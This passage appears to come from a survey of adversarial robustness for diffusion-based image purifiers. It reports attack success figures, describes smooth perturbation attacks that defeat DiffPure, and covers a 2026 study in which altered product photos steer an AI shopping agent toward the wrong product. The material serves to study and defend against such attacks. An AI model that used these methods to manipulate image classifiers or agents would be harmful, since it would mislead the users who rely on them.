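| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients; all ten purifications must succeed | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients; majority vote over ten | 39.5% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact gradients; average output over 50 purifications | 42.8% |

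The tests also used different classifiers and small samples of images, so differences of a few points mean little. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a still lower figure, 16.8%, for an attacker who knows the random noise in advance. Few real attackers would know it, but the result supports the view that randomness provides much of the protection. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) still use the older figure of 71.3% for DiffPure when comparing it with their new defence.

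Thorough tests are rare because they take so much computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion purifier with only nine steps and found a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%, but could process just 16 images a day on each high-end graphics processor.

Kassis and colleagues also argue that these attacks work mainly on the purifier. The denoising network is a learned model with exploitable errors, and an exact gradient steers it towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. This challenges the usual argument for diffusion purification, which is that its outputs follow the distribution of natural images. Their strongest attack makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, which noise hides poorly, and limits them with a learned measure of visual similarity. It cut DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet.

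This attack uses a different threat model from the usual budget. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.8% even with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure. *TARO* (2026) confirmed that accuracy with two standard purifiers drops to 0.0% under the same attack and reported that its own purifier does substantially better.

A purifier's effectiveness also depends on the distribution it learned. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on different datasets. With a model trained on photographs of food, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 7.7%. With one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, it was 37.9%, about the same as with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

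In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues tested purifiers placed in front of an AI agent that looks at a rendered shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change that still leaves the product recognisable.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker optimising through it |
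|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Same purifier, more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Diffusion was much better than compression against either attacker. Another purifier estimated from each image how much noise to add, and it was 18 points less robust to unaware attackers than a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy. Its estimator did not distinguish smooth changes from ordinary image content, so it added too little noise. Lin and colleagues treat the results in the last column as upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. Those results also come from only 60 pages, so the 57.5% is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction.
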